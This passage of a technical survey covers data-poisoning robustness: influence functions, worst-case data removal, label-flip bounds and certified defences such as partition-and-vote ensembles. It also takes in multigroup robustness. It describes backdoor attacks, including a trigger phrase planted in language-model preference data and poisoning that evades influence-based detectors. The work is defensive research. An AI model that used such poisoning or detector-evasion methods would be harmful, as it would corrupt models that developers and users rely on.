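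Here $\delta_z$ is the distribution that always produces $z$. A small fraction $\varepsilon$ of poison at $z$ changes $T$ by about $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{IF}(z)$. The *gross-error sensitivity* $\gamma^*$ is the largest absolute value of $\mathrm{IF}(z)$ over all points an attacker could add.

The *maximum bias* is the worst change that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of arbitrary poison can cause:

$$B(\varepsilon)=\sup_Q\big|T\big((1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q\big)-T(P)\big|.$$

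This is Huber's contamination model applied to $T$. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) notes that the maximum bias grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. In well-behaved cases the slope is $\gamma^*$. For larger $\varepsilon$, the maximum bias can differ greatly from $\gamma^*\varepsilon$.

### From a training point to a prediction

Write $f(x;w)$ for the output at input $x$ of a model with parameters $w$, and $\bar\ell(w)$ for the average loss on the training data. Suppose training ends at a minimum $\hat w$, where $\nabla\bar\ell(\hat w)=0$. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data moves to $z$, training ends instead at the $w_\varepsilon$ that satisfies

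$$(1-\varepsilon)\nabla\bar\ell(w_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\nabla\ell(w_\varepsilon;z)=0.$$

Differentiating at $\varepsilon=0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{dw_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla\ell(\hat w;z)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dw_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\hat w;z).$$

The *Hessian* $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\bar\ell$ at $\hat w$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. By the chain rule, the influence of $z$ on the prediction at $x_0$ is

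$$-\nabla f(x_0)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z),$$

where $\nabla f(x_0)$ lists how much the output at $x_0$ changes with each parameter. The influence is large if $z$ pushes the parameters in a direction that matters at $x_0$ and in which the existing data barely constrain them. A developer can compute $H^{-1}\nabla f(x_0)$ once for each target and reuse it for every training point.

In linear regression with loss $\tfrac12(w\cdot x-y)^2$, the influence of $z=(x,y)$ becomes

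$$(y-\hat w\cdot x)\;x_0^{\top}H^{-1}x.$$

The attacker can make the first factor arbitrarily large by choosing an extreme label, so the gross-error sensitivity of least squares is infinite. *Robustness of deepest projection regression functional* (2018) points out the same weakness for the least-squares parameters.

Some robust regression methods limit the influence on the parameters. If this influence vector has length at most $\gamma$ for every $z$, then the influence on a linear prediction at $x_0$ is at most $\gamma\,\|x_0\|$. This bound grows with the length of the input, like the earlier bound based on parameter error, so a developer who computes the gross-error sensitivity only for the parameters would miss the difference between inputs.

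For a subpopulation, the influence on its average prediction is the average of the influences on its members. This average can hide harm, because increases in some predictions can cancel decreases in others. The group's average loss avoids that problem, and its influence formula uses the group's average loss gradient $g_G$ in place of $\nabla f(x_0)$.

Applied to the whole training set, the formula also explains why average loss is such a poor warning sign. The average loss gradient is zero at $\hat w$, so no added point has any influence on the average loss of the clean training data. That loss changes only by an amount of order $\varepsilon^2$. But if a group makes up a share $p$ of the data, the gradients of the group and of the rest satisfy

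$$p\,g_G+(1-p)\,g_{\text{rest}}=0.$$

The gradient of the group's loss can be far from zero. The group's loss can then rise in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while the total loss on the rest of the data falls by almost as much as the group's total loss rises.

If the model already fits the group as well as possible, $g_G$ is also zero, so the first-order influence on the group's loss is zero even though the model's predictions for the group can still change. A developer then needs the second-order term of the expansion. *Investigating Data Pruning for Pretraining Biological Foundation Models at Scale* (2025) includes this term in its measure of how one training sample affects a subset.

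### A common input and a rare one

Suppose the data contain only two inputs, one making up 99% of the examples and the other 1%. The model has two parameters, its predictions for the two inputs, and the clean labels have normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.

Least squares predicts the average label at each input. If an attacker adds a poison point whose label is $s$ too high, its influence on the prediction at that input is about $1.01s$ for the common input and $100s$ for the rare one. Both influences are unbounded because $s$ can be arbitrarily large.

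A model that predicts the median label at each input is more robust. For normal data, the influence of a single point on a median is at most $1.25\sigma$. The gross-error sensitivity is therefore $1.25\sigma/0.99\approx1.27\sigma$ for the common prediction and $1.25\sigma/0.01=125\sigma$ for the rare one. The table compares the resulting linear estimate for the rare input with the exact maximum bias at both inputs.

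| Poison $\varepsilon$ | Common input, maximum bias | Rare input, estimate $\varepsilon\gamma^*$ | Rare input, maximum bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0013σ | 0.13σ | 0.13σ |
| 0.5% | 0.0064σ | 0.63σ | 0.68σ |
| 1% | 0.013σ | 1.25σ | Unlimited |

At 1%, the poison can outnumber the clean labels at the rare input, so the attacker controls the median there. The *breakdown point*, the smallest fraction of poison that can cause unlimited bias, is just under 1% for the rare prediction and almost 50% for the common one. The linear estimate does not show this, because it only rises from $0.63\sigma$ to $1.25\sigma$.

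Average error barely reflects the shift either. With 0.5% poison, the rare prediction can shift by $0.68\sigma$, but this raises the mean squared error over the population by less than 0.5% of $\sigma^2$.

### Removing a few points to reverse a result

For most models, nobody can search all possible poison to find the maximum bias. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, study an easier problem, which is how far a result could change if someone removed a small fraction $\alpha$ of the existing data:

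1. Fit the model with a weight of 1 on every data point.
2. For each point, compute the derivative of the result with respect to that weight. This is the point's influence divided by the number of points.
3. Select the fraction $\alpha$ of points whose removal should move the result furthest in the chosen direction.
4. Remove them and refit.

If the result reverses in the last step, the developer knows that a small set of points controlled it. Checking every set directly is rarely possible. With 400 data points and one second per fit, trying all sets of four would take 33 years.

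Broderick and colleagues applied the method to a study of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The original estimate was that access to credit lowered business profits by \$4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of \$5.88. Removing a single household changed the estimate to a gain of \$0.40. Removing 15 changed it to a statistically significant gain of \$7.03.

Collecting more data does not remove this sensitivity. The estimated change is the standard deviation of the influences times a factor that depends on $\alpha$ and the shape of their distribution, and neither the standard deviation nor the factor goes to zero as the dataset grows. At $\alpha=1\%$, the factor is about 0.027 for normally distributed influences and at most 0.0995 for any distribution.

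The result in step 2 can be a prediction. For least squares with independent Gaussian features of variance 1 and noise $\sigma$, the influences on the prediction at $x_0$ have a standard deviation of $\sigma\|x_0\|$, and the factor at $\alpha=1\%$ is about 0.04. With 10,000 features and plenty of data, removing the right 1% of examples shifts the prediction at a typical input by about $4\sigma$, while the parameters move by only about $0.04\sigma$. An adversary who can delete training points could do this without adding any false ones.

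A prediction that passes the removal test may still be easy to poison, because an attacker can add points unlike any in the data. A least-squares prediction can pass if the result is large compared with the noise, even though adding one sufficiently extreme point could overturn it.

### Points that hide one another

The method can also miss a small set of points that controls the result. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) fitted a line to 1,000 points with a downward trend and a distant cluster of ten additional points. The slope was 0.52 with the cluster and −0.99 without it. When they used the method to find the ten most influential points, it chose a mixture of cluster points and ordinary ones, and removing those did not make the slope negative.

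Replacing the derivatives with the exact effect of removing each point didn't help. When one cluster point is removed, the other nine hold the line in place, so each appears unimportant on its own. A *greedy* search, which repeatedly removes the most influential point and refits, found all ten.

Poison in a subpopulation can hide in the same way. Suppose, in the two-input least-squares example, that the attacker has added mislabelled points to the rare input at a poisoning ratio of $\rho$. The sum of their influences is only $1/(1+\rho)$ of the change that removing them all would cause, which is half the true effect at $\rho=1$ and a third at $\rho=2$. Before the attack, the linear approximation instead overestimates the effect of adding the poison, by a factor of about $1+\rho$. Both errors are largest when the poison is most concentrated.

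Influence scores can also fail to reveal a single outlier. Huang and colleagues prove that the influence score of an extreme outlier tends to zero as the outlier moves further away. The score is a product that includes the residual, and the outlier pulls the fitted line so close to itself that it has almost no residual.

These errors matter most for models with many parameters. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) reports that ordinary influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing data when a model has about as many parameters as examples, or more, even for logistic regression. The rescaled version was considerably more accurate on real datasets and takes little extra computation. The paper also describes simple poisoning attacks that would evade a detector based on ordinary influence but not one based on the rescaled version.

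### Counting label changes

A removal search can prove that a prediction is fragile, but the prediction may still be fragile if the search fails. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore computes both lower and upper bounds on robustness. The attacker can change training labels and wants one test point to receive a particular label. *Robustness* here is the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and also gives the test point the attacker's label.

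This is the same as finding a classifier that gives the test point the attacker's label and disagrees with as few of the original training labels as possible. Gupta and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no efficient method solves it exactly for every dataset.

For the lower bound, they split the training set into small parts, solve the problem exactly in each part and add up the answers. A classifier that works for the whole dataset must disagree with at least the minimum number of labels in each part, so the sum can't exceed the true minimum for the whole dataset. For the upper bound, they add enough copies of the test point with the attacker's label to outnumber the real data, train a classifier and count the original labels it gets wrong.

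The table gives average results for four of the 15 datasets. The last column shows how often a classifier gave the test point the attacker's label after it was retrained with the label changes that gave the upper bound.

| Dataset | Training points | Lower bound | Upper bound | Attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4 or 0 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
| Film reviews, BERT features | 6,920 | 0.00 | 1,142 | 97% |
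| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |

Changing two training labels was enough to make a linear classifier misclassify one handwritten 0 as a 4. On average, though, the upper and lower bounds on the number of label changes needed to change a prediction are too far apart to be very informative. The lower bound was more useful for some individuals in the census data, where its median was zero but it exceeded 500 label changes for 5% of test points.

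These numbers also don't establish that an actual attack would succeed, because the definition requires only that a suitable classifier exist. Training may produce a different one that fits the labels equally well, which could explain why the attack on the digits seldom worked.

When the data are noisy, an attack can need fewer changes than the lower bound. Suppose 100 training examples have the same input, 51 with one label and 49 with the other. Every classifier gets at least 49 of these labels wrong, so the robustness of any test point is at least 49. But a learner that follows the majority changes its answer for that input after two label changes, and could do the same for a nearly identical test point.

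The loan data may be an example. Gupta and colleagues also ran IP-RELABEL, a method that uses influence functions and knowledge of the developer's model. It found sets of label changes for 60% of the test points, averaging 42 changes, well under the average lower bound of 111. The two averages cover different test points, so the comparison isn't proof. IP-RELABEL has limits too, since it found a set for every test point in only two of the 15 datasets.

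### Influence in deep networks

The derivation of the influence formula assumes that training ends at a minimum where $H$ is invertible, and that retraining on slightly different data ends nearby. Deep networks often satisfy neither assumption. Their loss surfaces have many flat directions, and two training runs on the same data can produce quite different parameters. Goldblum and colleagues report that influence functions have worked well for classical models but do not capture how modern deep networks depend on their data. The Hessian of a network with a million parameters also has a trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

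Retraining can show how good these approximations are. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on GPT-2-type language models by retraining with controlled changes to the data. They checked whether the training examples rated as influential for an output had properties relevant to it, using both grammatical phenomena and facts. The examples were relevant on average, but some lacked the property under test. A developer could use a ranking by estimated influence to decide which documents to read first, but it would not be enough to prove that a prediction is safe.

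### Finding vulnerable images without attacking them

For image classifiers, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, propose measures that do not use the Hessian. The simplest is how often networks classify a test image correctly while training on clean data. The researchers trained 100 networks on clean CIFAR-10 data, each from different starting parameters and for 40 passes through the data. They checked each network once per pass, and an image's score is the share of these 4,000 checks in which the network classified it correctly.

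They then used gradient matching to attack the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring test images of each class, with 1% poison. For planes, the average success rate was 93.83% for low scorers and 47.28% for high scorers. Some attacks on low scorers may have succeeded even without poison, but this accounts for at most about 11 points of the 47-point gap.

The score works less well away from the extremes. For 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with attack success was −0.144, which accounts for only about 2% of the variation. The correlation was stronger for another attack, Bullseye Polytope, at −0.511. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and 500 training images per class, the score did not rank targets reliably. In one test of gradient matching, the attack succeeded more often on high scorers (66%) than on low scorers (25%). Xu and colleagues suspect that the network had not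 learned the classes well enough for its behaviour during training to be informative.

A developer can't use the finished network's confidence instead. One test compared two groups of plane images that the attacker wanted classified as birds, one with higher accuracy over clean runs than the other. The network's average confidence was over 99% in both groups, but the attack succeeded 47% of the time in the higher-accuracy group and 91% of the time in the other.

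The score also says nothing about which wrong class is easiest to produce. For this, they define the *poisoning distance* $\delta$ as the smallest single gradient step that makes a clean network give the target $x_0$ the wrong label $y'$:

$$\delta=\min\big\{\eta>0:\ \hat w-\eta\,\nabla\ell(\hat w;x_0,y')\ \text{assigns}\ x_0\ \text{to}\ y'\big\}.$$

Let $w_p$ be the parameters after that step. Poisoned training can settle at $w_p$ only if the gradients of the poison cancel those of the clean data. Each poison example can contribute only a limited amount $C$ to this along $w_p$, where $C$ depends on the number of classes. The fraction of poison must therefore be at least

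$$\tau=\max\Big\{\frac{\langle w_p,\nabla\bar\ell(w_p)\rangle}{C},\,0\Big\},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss on clean data.

In a classification version of the two-input example, $\delta$ is the same for both inputs if the model is equally confident about them, because the step depends only on the current parameters. But $\tau$ is 99 times smaller for the rare input, because 99 times fewer clean examples oppose the change there.

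To test both measures, Xu and colleagues compared the wrong class that was easiest to produce with the hardest one for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Both $\delta$ and $\tau$ ranked the two correctly in eight cases. The differences between the easiest and hardest classes were usually small compared with the variation between images, so neither measure is reliable for a single image. $\tau$ also isn't a minimum for every attack, because an attacker could produce the wrong label with parameters other than $w_p$.

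Once a developer has a trained network, computing $\delta$ for all nine wrong classes takes 1.3 seconds per image, and computing $\tau$ takes about 30 seconds. Accuracy over clean runs takes much more computation because it requires many training runs, though one set of runs gives scores for all test images. All of these measures also require clean data. Someone who suspects poisoning may have only the suspect data, and the poison could already have changed the scores.

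Whichever measure they use, developers have to decide which predictions to check. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give more than a million combinations, and an attacker may choose a group that none of them describes. For a trigger attack, developers would first have to know or guess the trigger.

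## Guarantees stated for each prediction or each subpopulation

A *certificate*, unlike an estimate of sensitivity, proves that a prediction will stay the same if an attacker makes no more than a stated number of changes to the training data.

### Partition and vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains certificates from the same kind of vote as the learner of Hanneke and colleagues, with one model for each part of the training set. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after division by the number of parts.

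An attacker who inserts or removes one example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 50 models cast 33 votes for one class, 10 for a second and 7 for a third. At worst, each insertion moves one vote from the leader to the runner-up. After 11 insertions the leader still wins by 22 votes to 21, but a twelfth could reverse the result. The certificate for this prediction is therefore 11.

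Altering an example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the altered version may belong to a different part. The same votes therefore protect against only five altered examples.

The proof makes no assumptions about the population or the type of model, but training has to be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed. The developer can compute the certificate without clean data. If the poison in the training data consists of at most 11 inserted examples, the ensemble would have given the same answer without them.

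*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that per-prediction certificates also cover triggers, provided that the trigger wouldn't work on models trained without poison. A certificate for a triggered input guarantees that the clean ensemble would have given that input the same answer.

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or removals on MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training. The figure was 20 on German traffic signs and nine on CIFAR-10.

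A certificate of nine changes covers four altered images. The gradient-matching attacks on CIFAR-10 altered 500 images and the trigger attack of Yang and colleagues altered 20, so the certificate rules out neither. Either attack might still fail against the ensemble, because the certificate assumes that a single bad example gives the attacker full control of a model's vote, which is usually far too pessimistic.

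Levine and Feizi get larger certificates if the attacker can change only labels. Each model then trains on all the images but uses only the labels in its own part. Predictions for at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images were certified against over 300 label changes. This variant doesn't cover the label-flipping attack of Jagielski and colleagues, because that attack adds new examples.

A certificate cannot exceed half the number of models, and each model is trained on its own part of the data, so tolerating 500 insertions requires at least 1,000 parts. Splitting MNIST into 1,000 parts leaves 60 images in each, which is enough to learn something about digits. Splitting CIFAR-10 the same way leaves 50, or about five photographs of each class.

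*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificates by using each example in several models. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness if the conjecture is true and the models learn from as few examples as possible. Further progress would then have to come mainly from models that need less data rather than from better voting schemes.

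### Certifying that the answer is correct

A stable prediction can still be wrong. A spam filter that labels every message legitimate has a perfect certificate for each prediction, because no poisoned training data can change its labels.

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that return a label together with a corruption level $\eta$. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the attacker has corrupted at most a fraction $\eta$ of the training data and the true classifier is among those the learner considers.

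Suppose a spam filter has 1,000 training messages and has to classify a new one. Among the classifiers in the class that label the new message spam, the best makes 3 mistakes on the training set, and among those that label it legitimate, the best makes 40. The true classifier makes no mistakes on clean data, so each of its training mistakes comes from a corrupted example. If the new message were legitimate, the attacker would have had to corrupt at least 40 examples. The answer "spam" is therefore correct if the attacker corrupted at most 39, and the learner returns it with $\eta=3.9\%$.

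The learner finds these two numbers by searching twice for the classifier with the fewest training mistakes, once after adding many copies of the message labelled spam and once after adding many copies labelled legitimate. Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can give such guarantees for a larger set of inputs.

The size of that set depends on the number of features. By relabelling half of the training examples on which two classifiers disagree, an attacker can make the true classifier indistinguishable from any other that disagrees with it on a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of the inputs. The learner then can't guarantee a correct prediction on any of those inputs. For linear classifiers through the origin with isotropic Gaussian inputs, this rules out a guarantee for every input within an angle of $2\pi\varepsilon$ of the boundary. With $\varepsilon=0.1\%$ and unlimited data, that is about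 1.5% of inputs if there are 10 features, 5% if there are 100 and 47% if there are 10,000.

An attacker can't make this learner confidently wrong, but can make it lose confidence in its answer on a chosen input. In the agnostic setting, where no classifier in the class is perfect, a confident answer can be wrong, but only if every low-error classifier in the class also gets that input wrong.

The approach is of little use for large neural networks. A network that can fit almost any set of labels can usually classify a new input either way without making more training mistakes, so $\eta$ would be close to zero. Finding the classifier with the fewest training mistakes is also hard in general. Balcan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for linear classifiers when the inputs follow a log-concave distribution, a family that includes the Gaussian.

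### Exact certificates for ordinary training

Partition and vote requires the developer to replace one model with many. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, February 2026) shows how to certify a single model trained in the usual way. The method represents the attacker's choices, every step of training and the final test as one *mixed-integer program*, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For instance, each training example has a variable that is 1 if the attacker alters the example and 0 if not.

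Each attack a solver finds gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage, and solving easier versions of the problem with fewer restrictions gives an upper bound. When the two bounds are equal, the developer knows the worst-case damage exactly.

Sosnin and colleagues tested this on linear models with 80 to 320 training examples, allowing the solver an hour per problem. On an artificial dataset with 100 training examples, it found the provably worst attack for up to five label changes. There are 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. For larger budgets the solver ran out of time, but its upper bound was still a valid certificate. Earlier methods that rely on looser bounds could not guarantee accuracy above zero on these datasets.

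The experiments certify the total test error or the training loss, so the guarantees are for aggregate error. Sosnin and colleagues describe how to change the program's objective to cover a single target or a trigger, but they don't test this. Each certificate also holds for only one choice of starting parameters and one order of the training data. For now the method is most useful for checking, on small problems, the extent to which looser certificates overstate the danger.

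### Certificates for generated text

A language model generates text one token at a time, and changing one token affects all the later ones. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) apply partition and vote to this setting by having all the models vote on each token before any of them generates the next.

They distinguish *stability*, which means that the attacker can't change the output at all, from *validity*, which means that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output, though other changes may be possible. Suppose 20 models split their votes 8, 7 and 5 among three harmless answers. A single insertion could turn the 8 and 7 into 7 and 8 by switching one vote, so stability can't be certified. But a harmful fourth answer with no votes needs at least five insertions to tie with the others.

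In one experiment, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned a model with one billion parameters to choose which of 150 tools to use for a request. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to obtain a different tool call. That is nearly the maximum possible with 500 models, so almost all of them must have produced the same tool call.

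The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Training all the copies took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but answering a request took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel would remove the delay but would require much more hardware. When Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned only the last three layers, answers came about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

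All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, which is probably why 100 examples are enough to train each one. But poison in the pretraining data would affect every copy, so the certificate covers only the fine-tuning data.

Ghitu and Wicker also fine-tuned three models on human preferences between pairs of responses, using 20 parts. The table gives the share of prompts for which they could certify that the first token of the response was stable. The run-off version adds a second round of voting between the leading tokens.

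| Model | Plain vote, 1 change | Plain vote, 9 changes | Run-off, 1 change | Run-off, 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 94.6% | 45.5% | 100% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 86.3% | 9.6% | 100% | 42.4% |
| Qwen 1.5, 4 billion | 91.8% | 22.5% | 100% | 53.9% |

These certificates cover only the beginning of a response. With the run-off, the certified part averaged about eight tokens for one change and about one token for nine changes.

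The ensembles did much better against an actual attack. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data so that ending a prompt with "What do you think?" would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. In the three cases where the attack worked best on a single model, that model mentioned the subject 40 to 49 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Voting reduced the increase to less than 6 points.

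No certificate covers that result, because poisoning 10% of the data puts poison in all 20 parts. Voting may not fully explain it either. To keep total training equal, Ghitu and Wicker trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each ensemble member for 250. The members may have resisted the attack partly because they learned less from all the data, clean or poisoned.

### Certificates that include a trigger

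A partition-and-vote certificate doesn't help if the trigger can fool a clean model by itself. In October 2026, Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, published a method that covers this case as well. Their attacker may alter a limited number of training examples, each by a limited amount, and may also alter the test input by a limited amount. The defence uses random noise:

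1. Draw a small random sample of the training set.
2. Add noise to each image in the sample, and sometimes to the labels.
3. Train a model on the result and use it to classify a noisy copy of the test input.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and return the most common answer.

If the noise is large compared with the alterations, the noisy data have almost the same distribution with and without the attack. An *f-divergence* measures how much two probability distributions differ, and total variation distance is one example. The attack cannot change any vote share by more than the total variation distance between the distributions of the noisy data with and without the attack, whatever model the developer trains.

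For Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, samples of $k$ examples, training alterations of length at most $a$ and a trigger of length at most $b$, this distance is at most

$$\sum_{s=0}^{k}\Pr[s]\left(2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{s\,a^2+b^2}}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right).$$

Here $\Pr[s]$ is the probability that the sample contains $s$ altered examples, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With samples of 50 examples, 2% poison, and alterations a quarter as long as the noise's standard deviation ($a=b=\sigma/4$), the bound is about 0.14. Each class can gain or lose at most 14 percentage points of the vote, so a lead of 28 points is safe. Without noise, the developer could rely only on the 36% of samples that contain no poison, and no lead would be large enough.

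Rose and Oprea get stronger certificates by using other divergences. In one test, models told handwritten ones from sevens, and the attacker could alter training and test images by a length of at most 1. With 2% of the training images poisoned, the method certified the correct answer for over 45% of test images. An earlier method that adds noise without sampling certified no test images when more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned.

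Certification takes a lot of computation even for small images. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST task and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 task. The certificates hold with 99.9% confidence because these models give only an estimate of the vote shares.

These guarantees also cover only very slight alterations. In the trigger experiments on CIFAR-10, the limit was a length of 0.5. Gradient matching can change each of an image's 3,072 pixel values by up to 16 out of 255, which gives a length of up to 3.5 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Rose and Oprea found that the advantage of adding noise shrinks quickly as the alterations grow. On MNIST without a trigger, the certificates for alterations of length 2 were hardly better than those for unlimited alterations.

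### What average certified accuracy can hide

Researchers usually summarize certificates by *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate of at least some number $r$. This is an average over the population, so it can hide weak protection in one place just as average error hides harm. If overall certified accuracy is $A$, a subpopulation with share $p$ is sure only of a certified accuracy of

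$$\max\Big\{0,\;1-\frac{1-A}{p}\Big\}.$$

At $A=50\%$, a group that makes up half of the population might have no certified predictions. A group that makes up 1% might have none even when overall certified accuracy is 99%.

Small groups are probably often weakly protected, because many of the voting models are trained on few or none of their examples, as in Hanneke and colleagues' scheme. If a developer divides a training set into 250 parts and a group has 126 examples, about 60% of the models are trained on no examples from the group. Those models may still vote for the right answer if the group looks like the rest of its class.

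In the published results, protection varies widely from one input to another. For Gemma 2 with a plain vote, 86% of first tokens can withstand one change, but only 10% can withstand nine. The tool-calling certificates also varied widely when Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned only the last three layers. But these overall figures don't show whether the weak certificates are concentrated in particular subpopulations, so the evidence for that is still indirect.

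A *collective certificate* limits how many predictions in a batch a single poisoned dataset can change, and it can make protection look stronger than it is for any one input. For OLMo and a budget of nine changes, Ghitu and Wicker certified 55% of prompts individually against a harmful first token, but 99% collectively. An attacker who cares about only one prompt can still choose it from the 45% without an individual certificate, because the collective certificate only rules out succeeding on many of those prompts at once.

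Individual certificates let a developer check any group they can name, which a bound on average error does not. An attack with $r$ insertions can't change a prediction whose certificate is $r$ or more. The target damage is therefore at most the share of the group's members without such a certificate, apart from sampling error in the test set. A developer can also check the certificate of each new prediction as it is made and send predictions with weak certificates to a person, without naming any group in advance.

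### Limiting damage to the corrupted subpopulation

Certificates limit the number of poisoned examples but not where they are. *Multigroup Robustness* (Hu, Peale and Shen, 2024) instead lets the attacker corrupt any number of examples, but requires the effect on each subpopulation to be in proportion to the corruption inside it. For example, frequent false answers from one group in a survey should not lead to wrong predictions about everyone else.

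Labels are 0 or 1, and the model predicts a number between 0 and 1. Let $h$ be the model trained on a clean set $S$ of $n$ examples, and $h'$ the model trained on a corrupted set $S'$. The developer makes a list of subpopulations, which may overlap. A learning algorithm is *multigroup robust* if, with high probability over the draw of the clean inputs, every subpopulation $C$ on the list satisfies

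$$\Big|\mathbb E\big[(h(x)-h'(x))\,\mathbf 1\{x\in C\}\big]\Big|\;\le\;\frac{\big|N_1(S,C)-N_1(S',C)\big|}{n}+\frac{M(C)}{n}+\lambda .$$

$N_1$ is the number of examples in $C$ with label 1, $M(C)$ is the number of inputs the attacker has added to $C$ or removed from it, and $\lambda$ is a small allowance for error.

The left side is the change in the group's average prediction multiplied by its share $p$. Suppose a group has 100 of 10,000 training examples and the attacker changes ten of its labels from 0 to 1. The right side is $0.001+\lambda$, so the group's average prediction can change by at most $0.1+100\lambda$. Even if $\lambda$ is only 0.01, this limit is 1.1, so the bound is useless for a group of this size.

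Ordinary training can fail this test badly. Hu and colleagues consider a population in which half of the inputs have the label 0 and half have the label 1. Their learner can only predict 0 for every input or 1 for every input, and it chooses the label that is more common in the training set. If there are 5,020 ones and 4,980 zeros, it predicts 1. An attacker who adds 41 more correctly labelled examples from the zero half makes it predict 0. The overall error stays at about 50%, but every prediction for the other half is now wrong, and the attacker achieved this without changing any of that half's data.

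### Multiaccuracy

A developer could prevent this by training a separate model for each group, but this becomes impractical when there are many overlapping groups, and it gives up what the groups have in common. Hu and colleagues instead use a property from research on fairness called *multiaccuracy*. A model is multiaccurate if its average prediction in every listed subpopulation is close to the average label there:

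$$\big|\mathbb E[(y-h(x))\,\mathbf 1\{x\in C\}]\big|\le\lambda .$$

Suppose the learner always produces a model that is multiaccurate on its training set. If the attacker leaves the data in $C$ alone, the average label in $C$ is the same in the clean and corrupted sets. The models trained on these two sets must both approximately match that average, so their average predictions in $C$ are nearly equal, whatever the attacker does elsewhere. With enough data, this also holds for the population, as long as the learner chooses from a limited set of models.

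Hu and colleagues also prove a converse. Any multigroup-robust algorithm that gets the overall average right must be multiaccurate if it satisfies a similar condition on its set of models. Their proof compares the real data with copies in which every label is 0 or every label is 1.

To make a model multiaccurate, they adjust it after training:

1. Compute the total of the model's errors in each listed subpopulation, divided by the size of the whole training set.
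2. If some total is further than a tolerance $a$ from zero, shift all predictions in that subpopulation by $a$ in the direction that reduces it, and cut off any values below 0 or above 1.
3. Repeat until no subpopulation exceeds the tolerance.

Each round lowers the mean squared error on the training set by at least $a^2$. That error is between 0 and 1, so the procedure stops after at most $1/a^2$ rounds. With enough data, the procedure can increase squared error on the population by at most $2a$.

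The theorem needs a lot of data, roughly $\ln(2G)/(2a^4)$ examples for $G$ groups, and more if the original model is complex. If the attacker leaves the size of the training set unchanged, the allowance $\lambda$ is $4a$. With 20,667 examples and six groups, the smallest possible $a$ is about 0.09, so $\lambda$ is about 0.35. The theorem then guarantees nothing for a group that makes up less than 35% of the population, even if nobody has altered its data.

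### Tests on census data

The method did much better in experiments than this calculation suggests. Hu and colleagues tested it on 2018 census data from Louisiana, including a set of 20,667 people used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They compared ordinary models with versions adjusted by the procedure above using the same poisoned data.

One attack changed labels from 0 to 1 for a growing share of white men. The predictions of logistic regression and a small neural network became increasingly biased for white women, Black men and Black women, whose data were unchanged. The adjusted models stayed close to unbiased for these groups, with similar accuracy.

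In a more precise attack, Hu and colleagues targeted white women using only data from white men. They clustered the data, found clusters that contained white women, and added mislabelled examples of white men from the same clusters. The ordinary models became biased even at low levels of poison, but the adjusted ones did not.

Decision trees and XGBoost, a method that combines many trees, were already fairly robust, because a tree can branch on race and sex and treat each group separately. In a task about public health insurance, only logistic regression was affected much by the label changes.

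The experiments are less informative about small groups because the bias measure is divided by the size of the whole test set. For the Asian population, which makes up 2% of the income data, the measure can't exceed 0.02 however wrong the predictions are. Hu and colleagues noted this and used the four larger groups for their main comparisons.

### Attacks that multigroup robustness allows

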